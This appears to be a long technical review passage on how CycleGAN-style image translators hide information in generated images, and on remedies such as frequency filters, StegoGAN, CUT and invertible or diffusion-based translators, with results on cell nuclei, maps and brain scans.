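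The gain is much larger at the stricter threshold, where F1 rises from 43.3 to 67.4. (The text gives the gain in precision as 38.7 points, but the table gives 85.6 − 49.9, or 35.7. The published workshop version repeats the error.) Recall also improves at this threshold, so the filter must have improved the outlines as well as removing false nuclei. Plain CycleGAN's reconstructed masks were almost exact copies of the original ellipses, whatever F had drawn. With the filter, the nuclei in the images deviated slightly from perfect ellipses and the reconstructed masks followed them, so StarDist received outlines that fitted the images.

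StarDist might also have learned to use the hidden signal. In its training images, faint texture marked the position of every invisible nucleus. Using that texture would have improved its score during training but not on real images, which lack it. The paper doesn't examine this. One could test it by filtering the texture out of some of plain CycleGAN's images and checking whether StarDist stops finding the invisible nuclei.

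The denoiser scores 0.7 points higher than the filter at the looser threshold and 5 points lower at the stricter one, but both gaps are within the spread across runs and, with only three runs per method, mean little. The filter's advantage over plain CycleGAN at the stricter threshold is far larger than the spread and is the best-supported result in the paper.

The average for noise is a poor guide to a typical run. A mean of 50.3 with a spread of 37 could come from two runs near 72 and one near 7, in which case noise usually worked about as well as the other remedies but occasionally failed outright. Utz and colleagues suspect that noise makes training less stable. In their example images, noise stopped G from restoring invisible nuclei, but F's image also differed most from the original mask. Since they don't report how strong the noise was or any attempt to tune it, the result is weak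 evidence against noise in general.

### Smaller gains on uniform images

The other collection, BBBC039, has 200 images from a single experiment on one human cell line, and its nuclei look much more alike. For this collection, plain CycleGAN already produced good training images.

| Source of training images | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 92.1 ± 4 | 77.3 ± 13 |
| With frequency filter | 94.1 ± 1 | 85.7 ± 9 |
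| With denoiser | 90.3 ± 2 | 82.6 ± 10 |
| With noise | 79.1 ± 28 | 61.1 ± 52 |

On these images, the filter has the highest average at both thresholds, but its lead over plain CycleGAN is within the spread. Utz and colleagues suggest that the networks hide less information when the images are simpler, though they did not measure how much was hidden in either collection. The mask settings point to a more specific reason. Every BBBC039 mask contains at least 20 nuclei, whereas a Data Science Bowl mask can contain just one. If the real images differ in the same way, the BBBC039 discriminator would penalise an almost empty image as unrealistic, so F would be less free to omit nuclei.

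### Codes that survive a filter

The filter removes the frequencies in which Chu and colleagues found CycleGAN's signal. But F and G train with the filter in place, so they could learn to use the remaining frequencies. If the filter cuts the upper half of the frequencies in each direction, 16,384 of the 65,536 coefficients remain. At one bit each, they could hold more than twice the 6,000 bits needed to describe a crowded mask.

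Networks built to hide messages can work under such limits. *HiDDeN* (2018) jointly trains an encoder to hide a message in an image and a decoder to recover it. One version has a layer between them that imitates JPEG compression by keeping only 25 low-frequency coefficients for brightness and 9 for each colour channel. The message passes through this layer during training, so any code the networks learn must use the remaining coefficients. *Low-frequency Image Deep Steganography* (2023) penalises high frequencies directly, so that its network hides a whole picture in the low frequencies of another.

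These systems are explicitly trained to hide information, but CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss also rewards any code that gets through. Nuclei are broad, smooth shapes, so an obvious code would be to draw a nucleus too dim for a person to notice. Suppose F brightens an ellipse of 250 pixels by one level on a 0–255 scale. The filter leaves most of that patch intact. Random noise would not necessarily hide it either. If the noise is independent at each pixel with a standard deviation of three levels, the average over the ellipse has a standard deviation of only $3/\sqrt{250}$, or about 0.19 levels, so G could still easily detect the one-level shift.

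Utz and colleagues report no sign of a hidden signal in images from the filtered CycleGAN. They found that the generated images closely matched the reconstructed masks, and StarDist's high precision is consistent with this. But precision is not a sensitive test, so a small signal could remain unnoticed. With the denoiser, precision reached 92.3% at the looser threshold even though the researchers could still see nuclei in a reconstructed mask that were absent from the generated image.

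The paper also reports only one cut-off, 50%. Training with several cut-offs would show whether the signal moves into the remaining frequencies as the filter becomes stricter. One could then stretch the contrast of the filtered images, or have people and a separate segmentation network count the nuclei in each image and compare their counts with the number in the reconstructed mask.

Even if a code can survive the filter, training may be less likely to produce one. F can no longer store the mask in fine grain, which looks like the random noise of a microscope image and is hard for D_Y to penalise. It has to alter broader patterns, which also make up the visible nuclei. Drawing the nuclei properly then compares better with hiding a code as a way to lower the loss, especially if the masks contain about as many nuclei as real images do.

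Work on stained kidney tissue has continued to address the problem by changing the training loss. *DSA-CycleGAN* (2026) adds a loss that can constrain the translation from the target stain back to the source stain. It outperformed several other methods of preventing noise in the translated images, particularly when translating between stains that show very different amounts of information. It also improved the segmentation of glomeruli compared with plain CycleGAN.

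## Using the hidden channel on purpose in maps and brain scans

Two systems make use of the hidden signal, which the remedies so far treat as a fault to remove. *SteGANomaly* (Baur, Graf and colleagues, 2020) stops a translator from hiding information, then looks for brain lesions in the parts of a scan it fails to reconstruct. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues) moves the hidden information from the pixels into a separate channel that people can inspect, which keeps invented objects out of the translated images.

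### Finding lesions by blocking the signal

Unsupervised anomaly detection looks for disease using a network trained only to reconstruct healthy brain scans. Wherever the network's reconstruction of a new scan differs from the scan itself, there may be a lesion. The method doesn't require lesions to be outlined by hand, and it can in principle find diseases that were missing from the training data. But it works only if the network reconstructs healthy tissue accurately and fails to reconstruct the lesion. In *A review of deep learning-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in brain MRI*, Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) describe this as a balance that all reconstruction methods have to strike.

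An ordinary CycleGAN is badly suited to the task. Baur and colleagues point out that it can hide even kinds of information that were absent from its training data, and then recover the input almost perfectly. A tumour would reappear in the reconstruction, as the dots did on the white roof, and the difference image would be blank.

Their system therefore blocks the signal. X is the set of healthy brain scans and Y is a set of simulated images with lower entropy, so F simplifies a scan and G restores it. During training, a filter removes faint, high-frequency signals from the simplified images. G has to work from what is left and from what its weights encode about healthy brains. For a new scan x with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the map of possible lesions is the difference at each pixel:

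$$A(x) = |x - \hat{x}|$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a lesion has a brightness of 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1, and that healthy tissue in the same place would have 0.5. With a hidden signal, G might return 0.88, and the difference of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary errors. Without one, G would return something near 0.5, and the lesion would stand out with a difference of about 0.4.

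*StegoGAN* describes this design as harnessing steganography, but the design exposes the lesion by blocking the hidden channel. The filter is close to the one that Utz and colleagues later used for cell nuclei. Baur and colleagues added a use for the failed reconstruction.

The design has two foreseeable weaknesses. First, healthy brains differ in their fine detail, and any detail the simplified image cannot hold will also show up as a difference. Second, a filter for high frequencies does little to a large, smooth tumour, so if F leaves the tumour visible in the simplified image, G may restore it.

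Baur and colleagues report that their method showed potential in comparisons with other methods of the time. Behrendt and colleagues reviewed 89 studies and found that differences in scanning, processing and scoring make it hard to tell which models perform best, so the method's current rank is unclear. They also warn that such a system can flag a change of scanner as disease. Researchers have meanwhile taken up other kinds of network. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) covers 49 studies published since 2018, some using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

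### Tumours that appear and disappear

A translator can also put a lesion into an image of a healthy brain. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, using T1 and FLAIR magnetic resonance images, which show the same tissue with different contrast. They trained 11 CycleGANs to turn FLAIR images into T1 images. Half of the FLAIR images contained a tumour, and the share of T1 training images with a tumour varied from 0% to 100% across the 11 CycleGANs.

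A classifier then examined the translations of 300 new images. The larger the share of T1 training images with tumours, the more often the classifier found a tumour in a translation, whether or not the patient had one. CycleGAN removed tumours when the T1 training images were all healthy and added them when all of those images had tumours. The classifier was right only 80% of the time, but the trend across the 11 networks is clear, and the example images show tumours growing as the share rises.

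The discriminator pushes the generator to add or erase tumours because it can easily detect a generator whose outputs contain too few or too many. It similarly pushes a stain translator to invent macrophages. The cycle-consistency loss does not prevent changes to tumours because, as Cohen and colleagues note, the generator can encode what it needs for the reconstruction, which could include an erased tumour.

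Cohen and colleagues also trained networks on matched pairs. A network with a discriminator that received both images of a pair gave steadier results, though its pixel errors still changed with the share of tumours. A network trained only on pixel differences was the least biased, but it failed on tumours if its training images contained none. They advised doctors not to interpret translated images directly. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an extra reconstruction loss for regions that an expert has marked, such as tumours. This requires annotation, which unpaired training is often meant to avoid.

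### Place names in aerial photographs

Wu and colleagues call content in one domain unmatchable if it has no counterpart in the other. Their clearest example is a place name such as "Les Ormes", which may be printed across a map but isn't written on the ground.

In this experiment, X is the set of aerial photographs and Y is the set of maps with names. Names create the same conflict as roof colours, but in the opposite direction. G, now the sending generator, turns a map into a photograph, which should not contain lettering. F, the receiving generator, then has to print the right name in the right place.

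Names also cause trouble when F starts from a real photograph. D_Y has learned that maps usually have names, so F makes some up. Both this and G's hiding of real names happen because the names can't be matched to anything in the photograph. Wu and colleagues propose giving F the names explicitly during training, so that neither is necessary.

### One map through the cycle

StegoGAN splits each generator into an encoder, which turns an image into a grid of internal features, and a decoder, which turns features into an image. Given a map y that shows a river, a road and the name "Les Ormes", G's encoder produces features $h = G_{enc}(y)$. In the standard generator, the grid has 64 by 64 positions with 256 values at each.

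A small network M then gives every one of these values a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the information has no counterpart in a photograph. The scores form a mask that divides the features into two parts:

$$h_{un} = M(h) \odot h, \qquad h_{match} = (1 - M(h)) \odot h$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication value by value. Suppose a feature that responds to the lettering has a value of 4.0 and a score of 0.95 in M. Then 3.8 goes into the unmatchable part and 0.2 into the matchable part. If a feature for the road has a value of 3.0 and a score of 0.02, almost all of it (2.94) goes into the matchable part.

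G's decoder makes the photograph from the matchable part alone, $x' = G_{dec}(h_{match})$. It should show the river, the road and no letters. Before F receives the photograph, the program adds weak random noise z to disrupt any code in the pixels. F's encoder processes the noisy photograph, and the program adds the unmatchable features to the result:

$$y' = F_{dec}\big(F_{enc}(x' + z) + h_{un}\big)$$

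F's decoder now has the river and road from the photograph and the name from $h_{un}$, so it can draw the complete map. The cycle-consistency loss compares y' with y as usual.

M learns which parts of the map are text from the losses, without labels. D_X penalises photographs with letters in them, so the name can't stay in the matchable part, but the cycle-consistency loss requires it in y', so it has to take the other route. To stop everything else from taking that route, Wu and colleagues penalise the mask with a measure based on the square roots of its scores. Two scores of 0.5 add about 1.41 to the sum of square roots, whereas a 1 and a 0 add only 1. The penalty therefore favours a mask with mostly zero scores and few intermediate ones.

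Next, the program takes a real photograph x of some other place and has F translate it twice:

$$\hat{y}_{un} = F_{dec}\big(F_{enc}(x) + h_{un}\big), \qquad \hat{y} = F(x)$$

The version with $h_{un}$ includes the name "Les Ormes", taken from the unrelated map y. The name is wrong for this place, but D_Y accepts it because it doesn't receive the photograph as input, so inventing another name would not reduce F's loss. A further loss makes the two versions agree wherever the mask finds only matchable content, so that the plain version $\hat{y}$ also learns to draw proper roads and rivers. After training, a user needs only F(x), without the extra route.

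### Fewer invented names, roads and tumours

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets whose training collections differ by one class of object. The test images come in matched pairs and contain no objects of that class, so the network must have added any that appear in a translation.

The French maps come from IGN, the national mapping agency. The training set has 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps with place names, and the test set has 900 photographs and matching maps without them. The brain scans come from the 2018 edition of BraTS, a public collection of tumour images. The training set has 800 healthy images of one type and 800 images of another type, 60% of which show a tumour. The test set has 335 healthy pairs.

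*StegoGAN* is inconsistent about the direction of the brain-scan test. The main text describes translating T1 images into FLAIR, but the heading of the results table gives the reverse. *Dataset for the paper* (2024), the page where the researchers released the images, matches the main text, with healthy T1 images as the sources and the tumours in the FLAIR images. The heading may be left over from Cohen and colleagues, who translated FLAIR into T1 and whose procedure Wu and colleagues adapted.

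In the table, pixel error is the root mean square difference from the correct image (for the maps, on a scale of 0 to 255). A pretrained tumour detector counted the false tumours. DRIT, GcGAN, CUT and SRUNIT are other systems for unpaired training.

| System | Pixel error, French maps | Pixels within 2 levels, French maps | Pixel error, brain scans | False tumour pixels per 10,000 | False tumours per instance |
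|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.0 | 15.1% | 39.9 | 21.9 | 22.7% |
| DRIT | 34.8 | 33.6% | 53.0 | 18.5 | 41.2% |
| GcGAN | 32.7 | 54.5% | 41.7 | 24.7 | 22.4% |
| CUT | 30.5 | 46.7% | 39.8 | 17.0 | 23.0% |
| SRUNIT | 32.3 | 48.8% | 42.5 | 15.1 | 21.8% |
| StegoGAN | 22.5 | 66.1% | 36.3 | 1.1 | 4.2% |

StegoGAN's advantage is largest for false tumours, where it produces about a twentieth as many false pixels as CycleGAN. In a 256-by-256-pixel image, StegoGAN would produce about 7 false pixels and CycleGAN about 144.

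The French maps are less direct evidence, because the paper has no count of invented letters for them and pixel error also depends on how well a system draws roads, fields and colours. Only 15.1% of CycleGAN's pixels were within 2 levels of the correct map, but 57.6% were within 5, so a large part of the map was off by a few levels. A hidden signal about the photograph could produce such errors, but so could a slightly wrong palette.

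For the Google maps, Wu and colleagues used motorways, which these maps always draw in the same orange. They removed every photograph with a motorway from the training set and varied the share of maps with one from 0% to 65%. The other systems drew more false motorways as the share rose, but StegoGAN drew none at any share. A program counted a pixel as motorway if its colour was within 20 levels of that orange, so it would have missed a motorway drawn in another colour.

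All three tests measure only whether a system adds features that shouldn't be there. The test images contain no tumours or motorways, so a system that could never draw either would get a perfect score for avoiding false ones. Cohen and colleagues had found that CycleGAN also erases real tumours, and the StegoGAN paper doesn't test for this. The omission matters because T1 images can show tumours too. The FLAIR tumours have no counterpart here only because Wu and colleagues put only healthy brains in the T1 collection. A hospital that used such a network on a patient with a tumour would need to know whether the tumour still appears after translation.

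### The price of the open route

The results depend on the weight of the mask penalty, $\lambda_{reg}$, which sets how strongly training discourages sending information by the open route. The table shows its effect on the Google maps. FID is a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, and lower is better.

| $\lambda_{reg}$ | Pixel error | False motorway pixels per 10,000 | False motorways per instance | FID |
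|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.1 | 0.1 | 7.7% | 254.4 |
| 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 141.2 |
| 0.3 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 1.1% | 86.1 |
| 0.6 | 25.2 | 19.1 | 16.8% | 103.5 |
| 0.7 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 22.2% | 110.1 |

If the penalty's weight is too low, the networks also send ordinary content through the open route. F then gets its roads and fields from the features, so it learns less about drawing them from a photograph, and its plain maps lose detail. Removing the penalty raises FID to 271.1. Removing the loss that keeps the two versions of each map in agreement does much less harm.

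At a weight of 0.6, the false motorways return abruptly. Wu and colleagues explain that too high a weight stops the model from using the masks. F then has no motorways to reuse and must generate false ones for its output to pass D_Y, as in an ordinary CycleGAN.

They used 0.3 for the Google maps and the brain scans and 0.25 for the French maps, and they acknowledge that the setting needs tuning. Tuning it for a new problem could be awkward, because the best guide would be a count of invented objects, which a user can't get without labels. They suggest looking at the masks instead.

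### What the masks mark

In the example images, the masks follow the outlines of place names, motorways and tumours, although training used no labels for them. For the French maps, Wu and colleagues also measured how closely the masks matched the true positions of the text. They repeated this measurement with the split between encoder and decoder at different depths in the generator's nine middle blocks.

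| Depth of the split | Masked area that is text | Text area that the mask covers | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 81.2% | 22.5 |
| 3 | 27.9% | 80.4% | 22.8 |
| 5 | 33.4% | 69.5% | 24.2 |
| 8 | 60.1% | 60.0% | 24.5 |

At depth 1, which produced the main result for the French maps, the mask covers most of the text, but nearly three quarters of what it marks is not text. The researchers also widened the reference outlines by 4 pixels around each letter, so the outlines cover more than the letters themselves. At depth 8 the mask matches the text much more closely, but it misses 40% of the text and the translated maps are somewhat worse.

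Much of the extra area at shallow depths consists of rivers and motorways. Both appear in aerial photographs, but trees may cover a river, and its colour varies. Wu and colleagues argue that this is a mismatch too. In their view, a shallow split detects differences in appearance, a deep one detects differences in meaning, and both are valid definitions of a mismatch. Any two collections of images differ if compared in enough detail, so what counts as unmatchable is subjective, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

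Whether StegoGAN suits a task also depends on the user's purpose. When Wu and colleagues used it to turn summer landscapes into winter ones, it added less snow than CycleGAN did. The snow has no counterpart in the summer photograph, but most people want it in a winter picture. The researchers recommend the method for maps and medical images, where accuracy matters more than appeal.

### What an open channel makes visible

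StegoGAN allows a cleaner experiment than adding noise to street maps or tissue images, because the noise could not isolate the hidden signal. A researcher can run F again without $h_{un}$ and compare the two maps. If "Les Ormes" disappears and the road stays, the name came through the open channel. The mask also shows roughly where the two image collections differ, so a researcher could spot an imbalance, such as tumours in only one collection, before anyone relies on the translations.

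The mask shows where information travels and how much of each feature takes the open route, but not what the features mean. At each position, F's decoder receives up to 256 unlabelled numbers and turns them into letters using rules stored in its weights. For example, a mask over a river doesn't show whether the features record the river's colour, its course or the trees along it.

An open channel also doesn't prove that the hidden one is closed. The noise has an amplitude of 0.01. The paper gives no pixel scale, but this is about 1.3 levels out of 255 if values run from −1 to 1, and 2.6 levels if they run from 0 to 1. By the capacity formula used for the aerial maps, a signal of one level could still pass at least 2.5 KiB through such noise, enough for some 200 ten-letter names and their positions. The open channel makes a hidden copy unnecessary, but the mask penalty applies only to the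 open channel. One way to test for a hidden copy would be to check F(x′), the map that F makes from the generated photograph alone. If "Les Ormes" appeared there, the photograph must have carried it. The program already computes this map during training, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often names appear in it, or what happens without the noise.

They also add noise only when the cycle starts from a map. When it starts from a photograph, G has to rebuild the photograph from F's map without added noise. The mask can remove names from that map's features, but F can still store the colour of a roof in the map's pixels, as it did in 2017.

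## Translation methods that reduce the reason to hide information

Noise and filters disturb a hidden signal, but any signal that survives them can still lower the training loss. Other methods change the loss, or what the generators exchange, so that F can produce a faithful map without increasing the reconstruction error. X is again the more detailed domain and Y the plainer one. The two photographs of the same house, $x_1$ with a red roof and $x_2$ with a grey one, are a simple test for each method. Both have the same correct map m, so CycleGAN cannot output m for both and still reconstruct both photographs.

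### A separate place for lost detail

Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, which F would write to and G would read. G would then receive $(m, c_1)$ for the red roof and $(m, c_2)$ for the grey one, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the contents of the new channel. Because these inputs differ, G could rebuild both photographs even though the visible map is $m$ in both cases. They also expected that G would have less need to magnify faint differences and would therefore be harder to attack. They left testing the idea to future work.

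The proposal leaves two problems open. Real maps have no fourth channel, so G would need another source for c when it starts from a real map. The channel is also so large that F could store a compressed copy of the photograph in it and draw a map of a different street, and the reconstruction would still be good. At 8 bits per pixel, a 256-by-256 channel holds 64 KiB, a third of the size of the uncompressed photograph.

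*Augmented CycleGAN* solves the first problem by replacing the channel with a code z, a list of numbers that follows a known distribution. Its main experiment uses almost 50,000 photographs of shoes (X) and drawings of their edges (Y), without using the pairing between them. F turns a photograph into a drawing, and an encoder E then works out what the drawing leaves out:

$$\hat{y} = F(x), \qquad \hat{z} = E(x, \hat{y}), \qquad \hat{x} = G(\hat{y}, \hat{z})$$

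F also receives its own code, which is omitted here. An extra discriminator pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution, so a user with a real drawing can sample z from that distribution and get a plausible shoe. A different z gives a different shoe. To keep G from ignoring the code, another loss requires E to recover z from the shoe that G made with it.

The researchers compared this system with a "stochastic" CycleGAN, which feeds random numbers to its generators but has no encoder. Its G produced a variety of shoes from a real drawing, but when given F's drawing of a particular shoe, it produced that shoe whatever the random numbers were, so the colour must have come from the drawing. Augmented CycleGAN produced varied shoes from both kinds of drawing. Comparing how G treats real and generated inputs is a useful test for a hidden signal because it doesn't require isolating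 the signal. However, the evidence consists of example images.

The researchers also added Gaussian noise to F's drawings and found that Augmented CycleGAN's reconstructions seemed more robust than those of the stochastic version. They concluded that information is stored in the codes "instead of being completely hidden in generated edges". Some of it could still be in the drawing. The code makes hiding unnecessary but doesn't penalise it. The experiment with two computer-rendered actors suggested that hiding can arise even when a low loss doesn't require it.

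Like the fourth channel, the code also makes a new failure possible. If F leaves a house off the map and E records the house in z, G can rebuild the photograph perfectly from a wrong map. The Gaussian requirement offers limited protection, because a code can look random and still be full of information, as a well-compressed file does. A short code would help, but the right length depends on how much detail the correct translation discards.

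### Asking less of the reconstruction

The two parts of the cycle-consistency loss can have different weights, and only the part that starts from a photograph conflicts with a faithful map, so one could lower that part's weight, $\lambda_X$. For the two roofs, faithful maps lead to a total error that averages at least 400 per photograph, with each value on a scale of 0 to 1. Averaged over all 196,608 values, the error is about 0.002, which adds 0.02 to the loss when $\lambda_X$ is 10 and 0.002 when it is 1. With the lower weight, a texture that D_Y might detect reduces the weighted cycle-consistency loss by less. But a texture that D_Y can't detect adds no adversarial loss, so it still lowers the total loss at any weight above zero.

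Setting $\lambda_X$ to zero removes the conflict. *StegoGAN* lists this as a known way to prevent steganography, and *iHQGAN* (2024) notes that recent methods with a cycle constraint in only one direction are also simpler to train.

However, the only remaining cycle starts from a map, so real photographs no longer take part in any reconstruction. D_Y checks only whether the maps F makes from them look realistic. F learns which map belongs to which photograph only from photographs that G has made. G could hide the map in the fine texture of these photographs, which has plenty of room for it, and F could learn to read it there. F would then perform well in training but badly on real photographs, which lack the hidden information. Something similar happened with the cell nuclei, where CycleGAN hid simple masks in richer microscope images, so noise or a filter would still be useful in this direction.

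Another method keeps both cycles but relaxes the comparison between the original and the reconstruction. *Learning image-to-image translation using paired and unpaired training samples* (2018) replaces the pixel-by-pixel difference with discriminators meant to judge whether the two images have similar content. The paper compares this to translating a sentence into another language and back, which can change the words but keep the meaning. If such a discriminator accepts a grey roof in place of a red one, training does not push F to record the colour. But training does not specify which differences matter, so the discriminator might also accept a missing tree.

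### Matching patches instead of rebuilding the image

Park, Efros and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, dropped the round trip because they considered its assumption of a one-to-one correspondence too restrictive in some cases. Their method, CUT, trains F and D_Y but needs no G. It replaces the cycle-consistency loss with a matching task, in which each patch of the map should be recognisable as the translation of the patch at the same place in the photograph.

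The first half of F serves as an encoder. With a small additional network, it turns each patch into a vector of length 1. For one place on the generated map, let v be the vector of the map patch, $v^+$ the vector of the photograph patch at the same place, and $v_1^-, \ldots, v_N^-$ the vectors of N patches from elsewhere in the same photograph. The loss for that place is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(v \cdot v^+/\tau)}{\exp(v \cdot v^+/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp(v \cdot v_n^-/\tau)}$$

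The dot product measures how similar two vectors are, and dividing it by τ, set to 0.07, magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of choosing the right patch out of N + 1. Suppose N is 15, and the map patch has a similarity of 0.9 to the right patch and 0.6 to each of the others. The probability is then 0.83 and the loss is 0.19. If all 16 similarities were equal, the probability would be 1/16 and the loss 2.77. Training adds up this loss over many places and several layers of the encoder, with deeper layers covering larger patches. A similar term for real maps discourages F from changing them unnecessarily.

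A plain grey roof on the map can pass this test whether the real roof is red or grey, because it only has to match the real roof better than it matches the garden. Park and colleagues found that comparing patches within one image worked better than also using patches from other images. They suggest that the encoder then doesn't need to represent variation that is irrelevant to drawing a zebra, such as whether a horse is white or brown. Roof colour is the same kind of variation. The loss is also close to zero once the right patch is clearly identified, so recording further detail barely reduces it. The cycle-consistency loss, by contrast, falls with every pixel that G restores.

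Some reward for hiding may remain, although the paper doesn't make this argument. Suppose a large field appears on the map as k patches with identical vectors, so that the same vector has to select k different patches of the photograph. The probabilities of those patches can't add up to more than 1, so the average loss over them is at least log k, or 3.9 for 50 patches. F could reduce this loss by giving each patch a faint mark, and the encoder, which trains on the same loss, could learn to read the marks. About 6 bits per patch would be enough to tell 50 patches apart. The encoder might not need marks if it can distinguish the patches by their surroundings. Park and colleagues write that the generator and encoder "conspire together" to make patches traceable, but their main experiments measure realism, accuracy, speed and memory, and don't show whether faint marks contribute.

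A separate segmentation network recognised the classes in CUT's street scenes, which were generated from label maps, with an average accuracy of 30.7%, compared with 25.4% for CycleGAN's. CUT also trained 40% faster.

CUT's failures are easier to see than a hidden signal. In one example, F put zebra stripes on the background because the horse was in an unfamiliar pose. In another, it translated a cat into a dog and added a tongue that the source image did not show. In the brain-scan test in *StegoGAN*, CUT invented tumours about as often as CycleGAN did, which makes sense because CUT keeps the discriminator. F can also omit an object more easily, since no second generator has to restore it.

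Other one-way constraints have different effects on how the two roofs are translated. DistanceGAN requires distances between source images to carry over to their translations, so it still pushes F to give the two houses different maps. GcGAN requires that rotating or flipping the photograph rotates or flips the map in the same way. Both a faithful map and one that consistently labels trees as buildings satisfy this requirement.

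### Translators that cannot discard anything

An exactly invertible translator uses one network, T, for both directions, and $T^{-1}(T(x)) = x$ holds whatever its weights are. A common building block splits the image's internal values into two halves, a and b, and outputs

$$a' = a, \qquad b' = b + t(a)$$

Here t can be any network. Subtracting $t(a')$ from $b'$ recovers b exactly, so no information is lost, however complicated t may be.

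The cycle-consistency loss is then always zero, so it provides no training signal. But $T(x_1)$ and $T(x_2)$ must differ, so at least one of them isn't m. The output has to retain information about the roof, and training against D_Y favours putting it where it is hardest to detect. Exact invertibility therefore forces a many-to-one translation to keep a trace of the source, whereas in CycleGAN keeping one is only one way to lower the loss. T could draw both maps correctly only if it had additional outputs for the colour, which would amount to a fourth channel.

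Some "reversible" translators are only approximately invertible. *Reversible GANs for Memory-efficient Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) uses ideas from invertible networks but treats its two translators as approximate inverses. *iHQGAN* describes another approach that trains one generator on swapped inputs and outputs and keeps a cycle-consistency loss for each direction. An approximate inverse can discard some detail, but a loss on the remaining error again rewards hiding that detail.

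### Translators in 2025 and 2026

CycleGAN is still in use, including for virtual stains, but much of the newer research uses diffusion models. Only some of these methods keep the round trip. *CycleDiff* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes several that adapt how diffusion models generate images without learning a translation between the domains, including SDEdit, EGSDE and, despite its name, CycleDiffusion. UNSB learns a translation in one direction. UNIT-DDPM, SynDiff and CycleDiff train translators in both directions with a cycle-consistency loss.

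In CycleDiff, a diffusion model estimates the clean image content C from a noisy image at each time t. Two generators then translate C to the other domain and back:

$$\hat{C} = G(F(C, t), t)$$

The loss penalises the difference between $\hat{C}$ and C with a weight of 10, the same as in the original CycleGAN. Noise between the generators would weaken a hidden signal, but CycleDiff adds its noise before F and passes F's output straight to G, so the loss still rewards hiding information. CycleDiff also works on a compressed representation of each image, so a hidden signal could lie in the compressed values and might not look like the fine grain found in street maps.

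Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCycleFlow*, use a single network for both directions. Its output v(x, t) is a velocity, meaning how the image should change at time t as it moves from a photograph at time 0 to a map at time 1. In the fastest version, each translation takes one step:

$$\hat{y} = x + v(x, 0), \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{y} - v(\hat{y}, 1)$$

If the program followed a smooth velocity field exactly, it would never turn two different photographs into the same map, so the red and grey roofs would produce at least slightly different maps. A single large step can turn both photographs into the same map, and the steps from photograph to map and back are not exact inverses. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a cycle-consistency loss, which rewards keeping the two maps distinguishable.

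They compared their method with earlier ones on the Google Maps data. The table gives the FID scores (lower is better). DCLGAN, from *Dual Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021), applies CUT's patch loss in both directions.

| System | Main constraint | Photograph to map | Map to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Round trip | 382.6 | 56.2 |
| CUT | Matching patches | 82.6 | 54.3 |
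| DCLGAN | Matching patches, both directions | 75.8 | 52.5 |
| SANTA | Short path between images | 70.3 | 72.4 |
| UNSB | Diffusion, one direction | 81.4 | 67.4 |
| UniCycleFlow, one step | Shared velocity and round trip | 74.5 | 51.0 |

CycleGAN's score of 382.6 is so poor that its training may have failed. Each score comes from one run, and Zhou and colleagues generally did not retune the older systems for each dataset. Their tests of UniCycleFlow's components are more informative about the round trip. Adding the cycle-consistency loss to the basic version lowered the FID for maps from 92.3 to 82.8, so designers still have a practical reason to use the loss.

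FID doesn't show whether hidden information contributed to that gain. It also shrinks each map from 512 to 299 pixels across, which blurs much of the finest texture. A map with a hidden signal could therefore score as well as one without.

Zhou and colleagues evaluate their translations with FID and a related measure, KID, neither of which tests for hidden signals. A single search of preprints found no such test for any diffusion- or flow-based translator, though one may exist elsewhere. The newer systems may still produce hidden signals, especially as CycleDiff and UniCycleFlow keep the loss that rewarded them in CycleGAN. UniCycleFlow would be easy to test because the Google Maps data include the correct map for every photograph. One could translate both the generated map and the correct map back into photographs and check whether details such as roof colours reappear only in the photograph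 made from the generated map.

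## Why the hidden code is hard to see or explain

Understanding what the pair has learned requires examining both generators together. A researcher who has only F can see how a map changes when the photograph changes, but can't tell which of those changes affect the reconstruction. Testing G alone shows which changes to a map alter the resulting photograph, without showing which of them F ever makes. The training losses are not enough either, because two pairs of generators can have equally low losses even when the same map encodes entirely different information in each pair.

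### Equal losses for shuffled maps

Zhu and colleagues added the cycle-consistency loss partly because the adversarial loss alone allows any permutation of the target images. But *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2017) pointed out that a reversible permutation satisfies the added loss too. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proved this.

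Let T be a rule that turns each street map into another street map, can be undone, and leaves the distribution of maps unchanged. Replace the two generators with

$$F'(x) = T(F(x)), \qquad G'(y) = G(T^{-1}(y))$$

The new pair reconstructs every photograph exactly as the old pair did, because T and its inverse cancel:

$$G'(F'(x)) = G(T^{-1}(T(F(x)))) = G(F(x))$$

In the other direction, $F'(G'(y)) = T(F(G(T^{-1}(y))))$. If the old pair reconstructed maps perfectly, F and G cancel, then T and its inverse cancel, leaving y. For the adversarial losses, if F's maps had the same distribution as real maps, the maps from F′ do too, because T does not change that distribution. G′ applies G to shuffled real maps, which have the same distribution as unshuffled ones, so its photographs have the same distribution as G's. Every ideal loss is therefore unchanged.

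For example, suppose each collection contains four images, all equally common, and T moves each map one place along the list:

| Photograph x | Map from F | Map from F′ | Photograph that G′ rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Park | River | Park |
| River | River | Motorway | River |
| Motorway | Motorway | Car park | Motorway |
| Car park | Car park | Park | Car park |

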